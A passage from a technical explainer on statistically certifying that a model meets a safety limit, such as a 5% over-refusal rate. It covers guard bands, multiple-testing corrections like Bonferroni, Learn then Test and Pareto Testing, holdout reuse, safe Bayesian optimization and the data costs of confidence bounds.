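The guide works through an example with resistors that should be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. Of the resistors the machine produces, 10% are out of tolerance. The inspection ohmmeter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and the manufacturer uses a guard band of 0.02 ohms on each side. Out of 100 resistors, inspection accepts 84, only one of which is out of tolerance, and rejects 16, seven of which are good.

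In a second example, a factory calculates the band from the risk it will accept. About 4.2% of its ball bearings wobble by more than the permitted 2 micrometres, and it wants faulty bearings that pass inspection to make up at most 0.1% of output. A band of 1.3 standard uncertainties achieves this, but the factory then throws away good bearings equal to about 7.5% of its output.

That band can be narrower than the usual two standard uncertainties because most bearings are far from the limit. OIML explains that inspectors have few chances to make mistakes when a process rarely produces borderline items. A developer can't rely on this, because an optimizer tends to produce borderline models.

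Guard bands can also extend beyond the limit. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit. This rule is reasonable when the aim is to avoid punishing innocent drivers. In the refusal example, it would mean approving every model unless the data clearly showed that it broke the limit.

### Setting the penalties on separate data

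The margin formula accounts for sampling error but not *overfitting*, in which a flexible model meets a constraint on its training examples partly by memorizing them. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to deal with overfitting without choosing a margin.

If the objective includes a penalty for violating a constraint, training can find the right weight for the penalty by alternating between two steps. One step adjusts the model to reduce the objective. The other raises the weight if the model violates the constraint and lowers it if the model satisfies it by a margin. Both steps normally use the same data, but Cotter and colleagues adjust the model on training data and the weight on separate validation data.

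Suppose a model refuses 5% of the harmless requests in its training data but 7% of those in the validation data. The weight keeps rising until the validation rate reaches 5%. By then the training rate may be around 3%, so the method has created a margin of 2 points, roughly the size of the overfitting.

The validation data influence the model only through the penalty weights, one per constraint. Cotter and colleagues prove that the error of the validation measurement therefore depends on the number of constraints and the amount of validation data, but not on the complexity of the model. The guarantee is loose. With one constraint, scores between 0 and 1, 400 validation examples, δ = 5% and a precision setting of 1%, it allows an error of about 11.5 percentage points, far too much for a 5% limit. The guarantee also applies to idealized algorithms, while the experiments used simpler ones.

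The first experiment was a simulated task designed to cause overfitting, in which classifiers had to find at least 97% of the positive cases. Using two datasets consistently brought the classifiers closer to meeting this requirement on new data, but slightly reduced their accuracy. The benefit was greatest for the largest neural networks.

The researchers then compared the two methods on four real datasets. The ordinary method used all the training data for both steps, while the new one split the same data in half. The table gives results on test data for one of the two algorithms they tried, averaged over 100 runs. The violation shown is the largest among all the constraints, so a negative number means the classifier met them all by some margin.

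| Task | Error rate, one dataset | Error rate, two datasets | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 17.3% | 19.9% | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Matching business records | 22.2% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Income above $50,000 | 15.6% | 16.9% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Repeat offending | 35.3% | 37.8% | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Enforcing the constraints on separate data clearly reduced the violation in three of the four tasks, but raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. It made no difference on the business records task, where the classifiers broke the constraints even on the data used to enforce them, so overfitting was not the main problem there. The average violation was still above zero in three of the four tasks. The method removes much of the bias from overfitting but does not account for chance variation in the validation data, so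 a developer would still need a confidence bound.

### Safe Bayesian optimization

In the examples so far, an unsafe candidate does no harm until someone deploys it. But a doctor adjusting a nerve stimulator can hurt the patient with a single bad setting, so every trial has to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for such problems. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest value of an unknown function f, such as muscle response, and tries only settings whose value it can predict to be above a threshold h.

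The predictions come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar results. For each setting, it gives an expected value and a standard deviation, which is small near settings already tried and large far from them. The lower bound is the expected value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

1. Find the settings that are certainly safe. A setting x′ qualifies if some known safe setting x has a lower bound of at least h + L × (distance from x to x′), where L is the steepest slope that f can have.
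2. Among these, pick out the settings that might be the best, and those that might prove further settings safe.
3. Try the most uncertain of the settings picked out, and update the model.

Suppose the language-model developer could measure over-refusal only on real users, and increased a strictness setting step by step. If the upper bound on over-refusal at setting 3 is 4%, and each step adds at most half a percentage point, then settings 4 and 5 are safe to try under a 5% limit. More data at setting 3 would lower the bound and might make setting 6 safe to try as well. The margin differs at every setting and shrinks as the developer collects more data.

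With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best it can safely reach. It may miss a better one on the far side of an unsafe region. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The user knows at least one safe setting to start from.
- The user knows the maximum slope L.
- The measurement noise has a known maximum size.
- The user knows an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of how large and how irregular the function is.

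Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a standard algorithm that has no safety rule. On 100 random functions that fitted the assumptions, SafeOpt very rarely tried a setting below the threshold, while the standard algorithm did so regularly. They also tested both on film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were all above the threshold, but the standard algorithm's fourth was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. Tests on records of 351 spinal stimulations in injured rats gave similar results.

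A simpler algorithm, which always tried the most promising setting among those known to be safe, was about as safe as SafeOpt. On the random functions, however, it sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings whose results would have shown that better ones were safe.

These experiments don't test what happens when the assumptions are wrong. The multiplier in SafeOpt's proof is also very large, about 90 standard deviations at the first trial with δ = 5% and a modest value for the model's complexity. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that, to their knowledge, every implementation had replaced it with a rule-of-thumb value such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee.

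They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function to see whether this mattered. With a multiplier of 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. With a newer, tighter formula and the correct norm, no run did. But when they entered a norm of 2.5, much too low for this function, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ was only 1%. They argue that nobody can currently work out a reliable limit on this norm from practical knowledge, and that a very cautious guess may stop the search from exploring at all.

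The alternative, LoSBO, takes the latest measurement, subtracts the largest possible noise and the largest possible change in f, and permits only settings for which the result is still above the threshold. If the user's bounds on the slope and the noise are correct, every trial is certain to be safe. An engineer may well know both bounds for a machine. The method doesn't suit a refusal rate, because the sampling error of a measured rate has no useful maximum.

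*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the scenario approach from chance-constrained optimization to handle different kinds of noise, but still requires a known norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tries to estimate the norm from samples. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) instead keeps the rate of violations below a chosen level using conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from past prediction errors. This method allows an occasional unsafe trial, so it suits problems where one failure is acceptable.

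### Pressing against the tightened limit

An optimizer will push its solution to a tightened limit just as it did to the original one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows this by setting a series of limits on the average harm score of answers from the language model Llama-3.2-3B. At the loosest limit, −2.0, the average was already −3.5 and the penalty weight was zero, so the limit had no effect. Under tighter limits, the average stayed close to the limit. The penalty weight rose sharply at −4.5, and at −5.0 no solution existed.

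Whether the search is pushed towards the safety threshold depends on the objective. In the original SafeOpt problem, the algorithm maximizes the same quantity that must stay above the threshold, so improvement moves the search away from danger. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) considers the opposite case, such as a drug dose that must not go too high, and notes that the search then naturally moves towards the threshold. The refusal example belongs to this second case.

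Reaching the tightened limit during the search is harmless if the margin covers the measurement error. Suppose the search pushes the measured refusal rate up to a tightened limit of 2.5%, using 400 requests. A model with a true rate of 5% has less than a 1% chance of a measured rate that low. The models the search finds at this limit may well have true rates of 3% or 3.5%, which are still within the real limit.

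The same reasoning appears in reinforcement learning, where the error can come from stopping an optimization after a finite number of steps. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) tightens the constraint in proportion to that error. After enough steps, the solution slightly violates the tightened constraint but still satisfies the original one, and the loss in performance shrinks at the same rate as without the tightening. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (2021) gets a similar result with a fixed margin, which must be small enough that some policy can still meet the tightened constraint.

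A safety margin fails if the developer underestimates the error in the measured rates. A search that compares hundreds of models with true rates of 5% or slightly more will probably find one that measures 2.5% by luck. The margin won't exclude that model, and only the held-out test could catch it.

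## Testing many candidates on the same held-out data

The held-out test limits the chance of a false pass for one candidate, but developers often test many. Suppose 20 models all have true refusal rates just above 5%, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A model at the limit passes the exact binomial test on 400 requests only 3.6% of the time, but if the developer tested 20 such models on separate samples, at least one would still pass 51% of the time.

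The chance is usually lower when the models are tested on the same 400 requests, but how much lower depends on how similar the models are, and the developer doesn't know that in advance.

The right correction depends on how the developer chose the candidates. If the developer listed all 20 before seeing any held-out result, the correction only has to account for 20 chances of a lucky result. If the developer, or an AI agent doing the tuning, sees one model's result before designing the next, later models can also overfit the 400 requests.

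### Dividing δ among a fixed list

The *Bonferroni correction* tests each of N candidates with an error probability of δ/N. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. The correction is therefore valid even when all the candidates are tested on the same requests.

With 20 candidates, each is allowed an error probability of 0.25%. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly at the limit refuses 8 or fewer of 400 requests 0.17% of the time, and 9 or fewer 0.42% of the time. Since 0.42% is above the allowed 0.25%, the cut-off drops from 12 refusals to 8. The last column of the table shows how low a model's true refusal rate must be for it to pass 80% of the time.

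| Candidates | Error probability for each | Most refusals that pass | True rate needed to pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 6 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4 | 0.8% |

The cut-off falls slowly as the developer adds candidates, because it depends roughly on the logarithm of their number. Even so, a good model becomes much less likely to pass. One with a true rate of 2.5% passes 79% of the time when the developer tests it alone, but only 33% of the time when it is one of 20.

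### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this kind of correction into a general recipe for machine learning. The candidates are usually different settings of one trained model, such as the threshold above which a filter refuses a request. The recipe has three steps:

1. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that it breaks the limit.
2. Compute a *p-value*, which for a refusal count is the chance of a result at least this good if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For 12 refusals in 400 it is 3.6%, and for 8 it is 0.17%.
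3. Apply a correction that keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below δ, and return every candidate that survives it.

Statisticians call the chance in step 3 the *family-wise error rate*. Controlling it at δ means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the returned set respects the limit. The developer can therefore pick whichever one refuses the most harmful requests, even if they use the same data to choose. If the set is empty, the procedure returns no model, as a Seldonian algorithm can.

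Bonferroni is one possible correction for step 3. *Fixed-sequence testing* is often better when the developer can guess which candidates are safest. The developer orders the candidates, likely safest first, before looking at the test data, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a model that breaks the limit only if it approves the earliest such model in the order, which happens with probability at most δ regardless of the number of candidates.

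Suppose the 20 candidates are settings of one filter, ordered from mildest to strictest. Each setting refuses everything that the milder ones refuse, so the number of refusals never falls along the sequence. Fixed-sequence testing therefore approves every setting with at most 12 refusals, while Bonferroni approves only those with at most 8.

This method depends on a good order, however. If the first model fails, the developer can't approve any model, even if the other 19 are safe. To reduce this risk, the developer can start at several points in the sequence and divide δ among them. A more flexible version, *sequential graphical testing*, gives each candidate a share of δ and, when a candidate is approved, passes its share to chosen neighbours.

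The difference between the corrections can be small when data are plentiful. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 photographs to choose among 1,001 thresholds for a program that labels objects. When they limited the average share of wrong labels to 50%, the program attached a median of 6 labels per photograph with fixed-sequence testing and 5 with Bonferroni.

In another experiment, the system had to satisfy limits on both wrongly rejecting normal images and missing the right label. With δ at 10%, the graphical method broke a limit in 10% of random splits of the data, the full rate allowed. A third approach, which computes a bound valid for all candidates simultaneously, was much more conservative. In a simulation with 1,000 settings and 5,000 data points, it found no safe settings even at a limit where both Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing found some.

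### Pareto Testing

Ordering candidates is harder when a model has several settings that interact. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the data to work out the order:

1. Split the data in two. On the first part, measure every candidate on all the metrics, both those with limits and those to be optimized.
2. Keep only the candidates on the *Pareto frontier*, where no metric can improve without another getting worse.
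3. Order these candidates by their p-values on the first part, smallest first. With several limits, use each candidate's largest p-value.
4. Run fixed-sequence testing on the second part, then choose the approved candidate with the best objective.

The first part influences only which candidates the developer tests and in what order, so a poor order costs performance but not safety.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model, speeding it up by skipping some of its attention heads, dropping some of the input, or stopping at an earlier layer. Combining these methods gave 6,480 settings. The goal was to minimize computation while limiting the loss of accuracy, with δ set to 10%. Bonferroni would have allowed each setting an error probability of only about 0.0015%.

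Across five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with guarantees, at every limit on accuracy loss tried. The comparison also included two methods that did not correct for multiple tests. One required only that the measured accuracy loss meet the limit, while the other required each setting to pass its own statistical test. On one task with detailed results, both exceeded the limit in more than the permitted 10% of runs. A confidence bound on each candidate is therefore not enough when the developer chooses among thousands.

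A correction for testing many candidates also doesn't protect a metric that isn't tested against a limit. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) tuned a wireless network with limits on the delay for two classes of traffic. When they controlled only one delay, the other exceeded its limit in 83% or 87% of runs, depending on which they left out. Pareto Testing controlled both delays.

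Their more recent extension replaces the single sequence with a graph, so a candidate that fails rules out only those that come after it in the graph. It can also use prior guesses about which candidates are reliable. When the task was to find a short prompt with an error rate of at most 20%, it found shorter prompts than Pareto Testing.

The graph method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of approved candidates that break the limit. This guarantee is weaker and a poor fit for a developer with a safety limit. If one of 20 approved models over-refuses, the share is only 5%, but that model may well be the strictest and therefore the one the developer deploys.

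### Limits that hold only on average

Before Learn then Test, *risk-controlling prediction sets* offered the same kind of guarantee for a single setting whose error only rises or only falls as the setting increases. This restriction removes the need for a correction, for the same reason that fixed-sequence testing doesn't need one when the refusal counts can only rise. For the filter with 400 harmless requests, the threshold is again the thirteenth-highest score, which leaves 12 refusals.

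*Conformal risk control* also sets a threshold, but it limits the average error. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the new case and the data used to set the threshold. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a filter whose error exceeds the limit, as long as the filters from other samples have errors low enough to keep the average within it.

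For the refusal example, the rule adds one imaginary refusal to the count:

(refusals + 1) / (400 + 1) ≤ 0.05

This permits 19 refusals, so the threshold goes at the twentieth-highest score. If no two scores are equal, the filter's true refusal rate then averages 4.99% over repeated samples, just under the 5% limit. But the true rate is above 5% in 47% of samples. With the threshold at the thirteenth-highest score, that share falls to 3.6%.

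The average guarantee makes sense for a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of separate filters and cares about their overall refusal rate. It is a poor basis for approving one model, because the developer has only one sample and will use whatever filter that sample produces.

Conformal risk control also requires that the error never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the average error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets. The paper's fix is to replace each error with the largest error at that setting or any more cautious one, but the result is useful only if the original error nearly met the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases its guarantee on how much the chosen setting changes when one data point is left out. If the change is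 small, the guarantee on average error approximately holds.

### How a pass or fail answer leaks information

All the corrections so far assume that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test data. But a developer whose model fails will usually change it and test again. Each test result then gives the developer some information about the 400 requests, which influences the next model.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how damaging this can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on fresh data. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data and kept only those that the held-out data confirmed, in effect learning only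 whether each attribute passed or failed. The analyst then combined 500 of the confirmed attributes into one classifier, which had over 63% accuracy on the held-out data but 50% on fresh data.

The same paper measures the leak in bits. If everything the developer has learned from the test fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possibilities for what was learned, and so at most 2ᵏ models that could come next. Each possible model is fixed in advance, so a Bonferroni correction over all of them is valid.

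Suppose the developer can submit up to 20 models, all tested on the same 400 requests, and learns only whether each one passes. If the developer stops at the first pass, the history before any submission is a run of failures, which reveals almost nothing about the test data. There is only one possible first model, one possible second model after a failure, and so on, for a total of 20. Dividing δ by 20 is therefore enough, and each submission can pass with up to 8 refusals.

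If the developer continues after a pass, perhaps hoping for a model that refuses more harmful requests, each submission can depend on any combination of earlier passes and failures. The 20 submissions then allow for 1,048,575 possible models. Each gets an error probability of about 0.000005%, so a model can pass with at most one refusal. The developer can avoid most of this penalty by agreeing to stop after a few passes. With a maximum of three passes, there are 1,350 possible models and the cut-off is four refusals.

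Revealing the measured rate requires a much stricter cut-off than revealing only a pass or a failure. If the developer sees the exact number of refusals after one failed submission, they could submit a different second model for each of nearly 400 possible counts. With δ divided equally among the possible models, the cut-off for two submissions is 5 refusals, which is lower than the cut-off for 20 submissions when the developer learns only whether each one passed.

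These corrections cover the worst case, in which the developer extracts as much as possible from every answer, deliberately or not. Ordinary tuning probably overfits far less, but the developer can't show that using the same 400 requests.

### Fresh data and budgets

The simplest protection against leaks is to use new requests for each submission. The developer then can't learn anything specific to the next test from earlier answers, no matter how many models have passed or how much detail the answers included. But the developer still has 20 chances to pass by luck, and so must still divide δ.

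The table compares the rules for 20 submissions with an overall δ of 5%.

| Rule | Harmless requests needed | Most refusals that pass, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the requests, reveal pass or fail, stop at the first pass | 400 | 8 |
| Reuse the requests, reveal pass or fail, stop at the third pass | 400 | 4 |
| Reuse the requests, reveal pass or fail, never stop early | 400 | 1 |
| Use 400 fresh requests each time, reveal everything | up to 8,000 | 8 |

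In this comparison, fresh data only lets a developer who would stop at the first passing model see the measured rates, but it helps much more if the developer wants to keep improving. Dividing the original 400 requests into 20 fresh sets does not work, because each set would have only 20 requests, and a model needs 117 requests without a refusal to pass at an error probability of 0.25%.

The shares of δ don't have to be equal. A developer who expects to succeed early could assign half of δ to the first submission, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the developer doesn't have to fix the number of submissions in advance. With 400 fresh requests each time, the first model is allowed at most 11 refusals, the second 10, the third 9, and the tenth only 4.

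### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues developed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that answers many questions from one held-out set while leaking less information about it. It compares a metric's value on the training data with its value on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training value, so the developer learns only that the model hasn't overfitted much. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. It also adds noise to the comparison, so that no single held-out example has much influence on the answers.

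In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The number that may reveal overfitting grows only roughly with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this a weakness and proposes a related method that can test a wider range of hypotheses.

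For a 5% limit, the larger obstacle is the amount of data required. Suppose the developer asks 20 questions and wants every answer to be within 2 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Even with the smallest possible budget, the theorem in the original paper requires about 28 million held-out requests, compared with about 8,400 under Hoeffding's inequality for 20 questions fixed in advance.

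The researchers didn't intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiments used much less noise than the theorem requires. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later gave explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout's answers. These bounds are at least as wide as the algorithm's threshold divided by √δ. With the 4-point threshold from the experiments and δ at 5%, the minimum width is about 18 points, so a developer with 400 requests is better off with a strict budget of pass or fail answers.

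### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem on a larger scale, because participants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score again. It rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can improve at most about 100 times, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the test set.

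Choosing the margin is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that automatically sets it to one standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one so far. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) notes that this is nearly the same as a paired t-test. This margin is lenient, since a test at the 5% level requires 1.645 standard errors.

Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n test examples, the error of the Ladder's best displayed score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. Hardt (2017) added randomness in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, which improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. With 400 examples, these expressions are about 14 and 9 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) simplifies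 the algorithm and concludes that a leaderboard must use something like the Ladder to prevent easy hacking or overfitting.

The Ladder suits the objective better than the guardrail, because it doesn't test whether a model stays within a limit. It can keep a developer from pursuing illusory gains in how often a model refuses harmful requests, where an error of a few points may be tolerable.

### Data that arrive over time

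Checking the result repeatedly as data come in also gives a single model too many chances to pass. Suppose the developer approves a model if it refuses none of the first 59 requests, and otherwise continues to 400 and applies the usual cut-off of 12. Each check has an error probability below 5%, but a model exactly at the limit passes one or the other 7.8% of the time. With unlimited data and a check after every request, it would eventually pass.

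A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer can check the bound after every request and stop when it clears the limit. The betting bound is an example because, if the model breaks the limit, the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

The gambler's capital is also an example of an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model breaks the limit. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares it to winnings at roulette, where a player who makes money on average has shown that the wheel isn't fair. Evidence from successive rounds is combined by multiplication, and the result remains valid no matter when testing stops. Ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to stop depends on the results,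 as Farzaneh and Simeone explain.

With the fixed bet used earlier for a 5% limit, a model passes when the capital reaches 20. This takes about 195 requests on average if the model's true refusal rate is 1%, about 295 at 2%, and about 615 at 3%. A bad model uses up data without passing, so the developer still needs to decide when to stop testing, but that decision can't cause a false pass.

With 20 candidates, a Bonferroni correction raises the required capital from 20 to 400. Since capital grows by multiplication, and 400 is 20 squared, each model needs about twice as many requests as it would without the correction. The developer can save some of this data by dropping models that do badly early.

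*Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) turns this into a full procedure. The procedure keeps separate capital for each candidate. In each round it usually tests the unapproved candidate with the most capital, but sometimes picks one at random in case a good candidate had an unlucky start. It stops when it has approved enough candidates or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The choice of which candidate to test next can depend on all earlier results, because the procedure sets each bet before the outcome is known.

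The researchers first applied the procedure to 20 policies for controlling a simulated running robot, with δ at 10% and 5,000 rounds of testing. It approved 32% of the policies that met the requirement when it picked policies at random, and 85% when it usually picked the one with the most capital. In a second experiment, which tested prompts for a language model, the adaptive version found half of the reliable prompts within 1,000 rounds, while random picking found less than a tenth.

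These comparisons isolate the benefit of choosing how to divide the tests among candidates. They are less informative about collecting a fixed sample and testing once, because the ordinary Learn then Test baseline also used p-values derived from betting. For yes-or-no results, exact binomial p-values would have made that baseline stronger.

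## What the protection costs in data and performance

A confidence bound has drawbacks even when the developer tests only one model. To pass, the model has to stay well inside the limit, so it refuses fewer harmful requests than the limit would allow. Some safe models fail by chance, and the requests kept for the test can't be used in the search. A developer who aims further inside the limit gives up more of the objective but has fewer safe models rejected. A larger test set reduces both losses but leaves less data for the search.

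### How the margin shrinks with data

The formula behind the earlier 2.5-point margin comes from NIST's *Sample sizes required*. If the limit is c and the model's true refusal rate is p, the developer needs about

n = ( (z(δ) × √(c(1 − c)) + z(β) × √(p(1 − p))) / (c − p) )²

requests for the model to pass with probability 1 − β. The top of the fraction changes little, so n depends mostly on the square of the margin, c − p. Halving the margin takes about four times as much data. The table applies this to the 5% limit, with δ at 5% and a pass probability of 80%.

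| Held-out requests | Highest measured rate that passes | True rate the model needs | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.8 |
| 40,000 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.3 |

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so ten times as much data divides it by about 3.2. The first 3,600 extra requests reduce the margin by 1.7 points, but the next 36,000 reduce it by only about half a point.

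The formula also shows which models are impractical to test because they need too many requests. A model with a true rate of 4% needs about 2,700 requests to pass four times in five. At 4.5% it needs about 11,400, and at 4.9% about 290,000.

Showing that a failure is rare enough can take many runs. Suppose an AI agent may damage a user's files in at most 1% of runs, and its true rate is 0.8%. The formula gives about 14,200 independent runs, which would take one machine about 100 days at ten minutes each. In that many runs, an agent at the 1% limit would fail 142 times on average and this agent 114 times, but each count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 or 12. With fewer runs, the two agents would be too hard to tell apart.

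The number of runs needed rises to about 144,000 for a limit of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.08%. But an agent with a true rate of 0.2% needs only about 630 runs to show that it meets the 1% limit. When failures are rare, making the system safer may well take less effort than proving that it is just safe enough.

All these figures assume independent test cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the one a developer planned with, the test needs four times as much data.

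### From margin to lost performance

How much performance a safety margin sacrifices depends on the slope of the trade-off between the objective and the guardrail metric. In an invented example, the percentage of harmful requests that the model misses is 50 divided by its over-refusal rate in percent. At the 5% over-refusal limit, the model misses 10% of harmful requests.

With 400 held-out requests, the developer has to aim for a true over-refusal rate of 2.5%, where the model refuses only 80% of harmful requests. With 4,000 held-out requests, the model can refuse 88% of harmful requests, and with 40,000 it can refuse 89.4%. On this curve, the first 3,600 extra held-out requests increase the share of harmful requests refused by eight percentage points, and the next 36,000 increase it by only 1.4.

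For small margins, the performance loss is roughly the margin times the slope of the curve at the limit. The slope here is 2, so a margin of 0.8 points should reduce performance by about 1.7 points, and the actual loss is 2.0. For the larger margin, this estimate gives a loss of 5 points instead of 10, because the curve gets steeper further inside the limit. If the curve were almost flat near the limit, even a wide margin would reduce performance very little. A developer can check how steep the curve is by training a few models of different strictness before paying for more test data.

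The 80% pass probability is a convention, and the best value depends on what happens after a failed test. Suppose the developer would then keep an old model that meets the limit and refuses 70% of harmful requests. On this curve, with 400 test requests, average performance is highest if the developer aims for a true over-refusal rate of about 2.7%, at which the new model passes about 70% of the time. If the old model refuses only 50%, a failed test lowers performance more, and the best target is about 2.3%, at which the new model passes about 87% of the time.

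### The choice of δ

A smaller δ requires a larger margin. The table uses the exact binomial test on 400 requests and the same invented curve.

| δ | Most refusals that pass | True rate needed to pass 80% of the time | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 2.9% | 83% |
| 5% | 12 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.0% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 1.4% | 64% |

Moving from 5% to 1% lowers performance by five points, unless the developer keeps the same target by collecting about 70% more test data. The loss is much smaller when data are plentiful. With 4,000 requests, the same change moves the target from 4.2% to 3.9% and lowers performance by less than one point.

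### Splitting the data

A developer with 500 labelled requests has to divide them between the search and the final test. More search data make the rates measured during the search more reliable, and more test data narrow the final bound. By a rough calculation using a normal approximation, the search has to aim for a measured rate about 3.1 points below the limit if it gets 20% or 40% of the requests. The margin is slightly larger at 50% and more than 4 points at 80%. The exact split therefore hardly matters as long as the test gets more than half. The calculation leaves out any direct benefit of extra data to the model, which would favour a larger share for the search.

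Published methods mostly use rules of thumb to split the data between the search and the safety test. The original Seldonian regression algorithms used 20% of the data for the search. A tutorial from the same group, UMass' *Safety Test*, uses 40%, calls this arbitrary and describes the best split as an open question. When the total is large, the test can take a much smaller share. In one experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test.

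*On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) presents a method for choosing the split that should give the shortest prediction intervals, without retraining the model for every possible split. Each additional split also leaves less data for the others. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that sets aside part of its planning data to choose among candidate plans, which helps only if the reduction in selection bias outweighs the loss from smaller samples. Researchers who want to report how often the approved models actually break the limit need another portion of data, as in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which keeps separate data for fitting, choosing thresholds and final evaluation.

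*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids splitting the data. It computes a confidence bound for every candidate on all the data, adds random noise to the bounds, and shortlists a few candidates whose noisy bounds look safe. The noise limits how much the shortlist can depend on chance patterns in the sample. The final bounds therefore need to account only for the shortlisted candidates and the small amount of information about the data that leaks through the selection, rather than for every candidate.

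One test of the method used data from a technology company that wanted to send text messages to the users most likely to respond. The goal was to keep more users without raising message costs by more than 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies, and δ was 10%. With guaranteed bounds and 12,000 observations, the method returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. The alternatives were three data splits and a Bonferroni correction over all candidates, and the best of them returned a new policy in 34% of runs.

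This case is hard for data splitting because the effects were tiny compared with the noise, and the policy that looked best on one part of the data often failed on the other. The advantage was smaller with approximate bounds. At 4,000 observations, Bonferroni achieved a larger average gain than the new method.

The experiment also shows the danger of too small a test set. When 75% of at most 500 observations were used for the search, 125 or fewer were left for the test, too few for a normal approximation to be reliable. With approximate bounds, up to 44% of the policies returned in this setting were unsafe. This percentage excludes runs that returned no policy.

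### Costs measured in published comparisons

The Seldonian Toolkit plots performance, the chance of getting a solution and the failure rate against the amount of data. Measuring the failure rate requires knowing which solutions are truly safe, so researchers usually simulate the data or resample from a large dataset.

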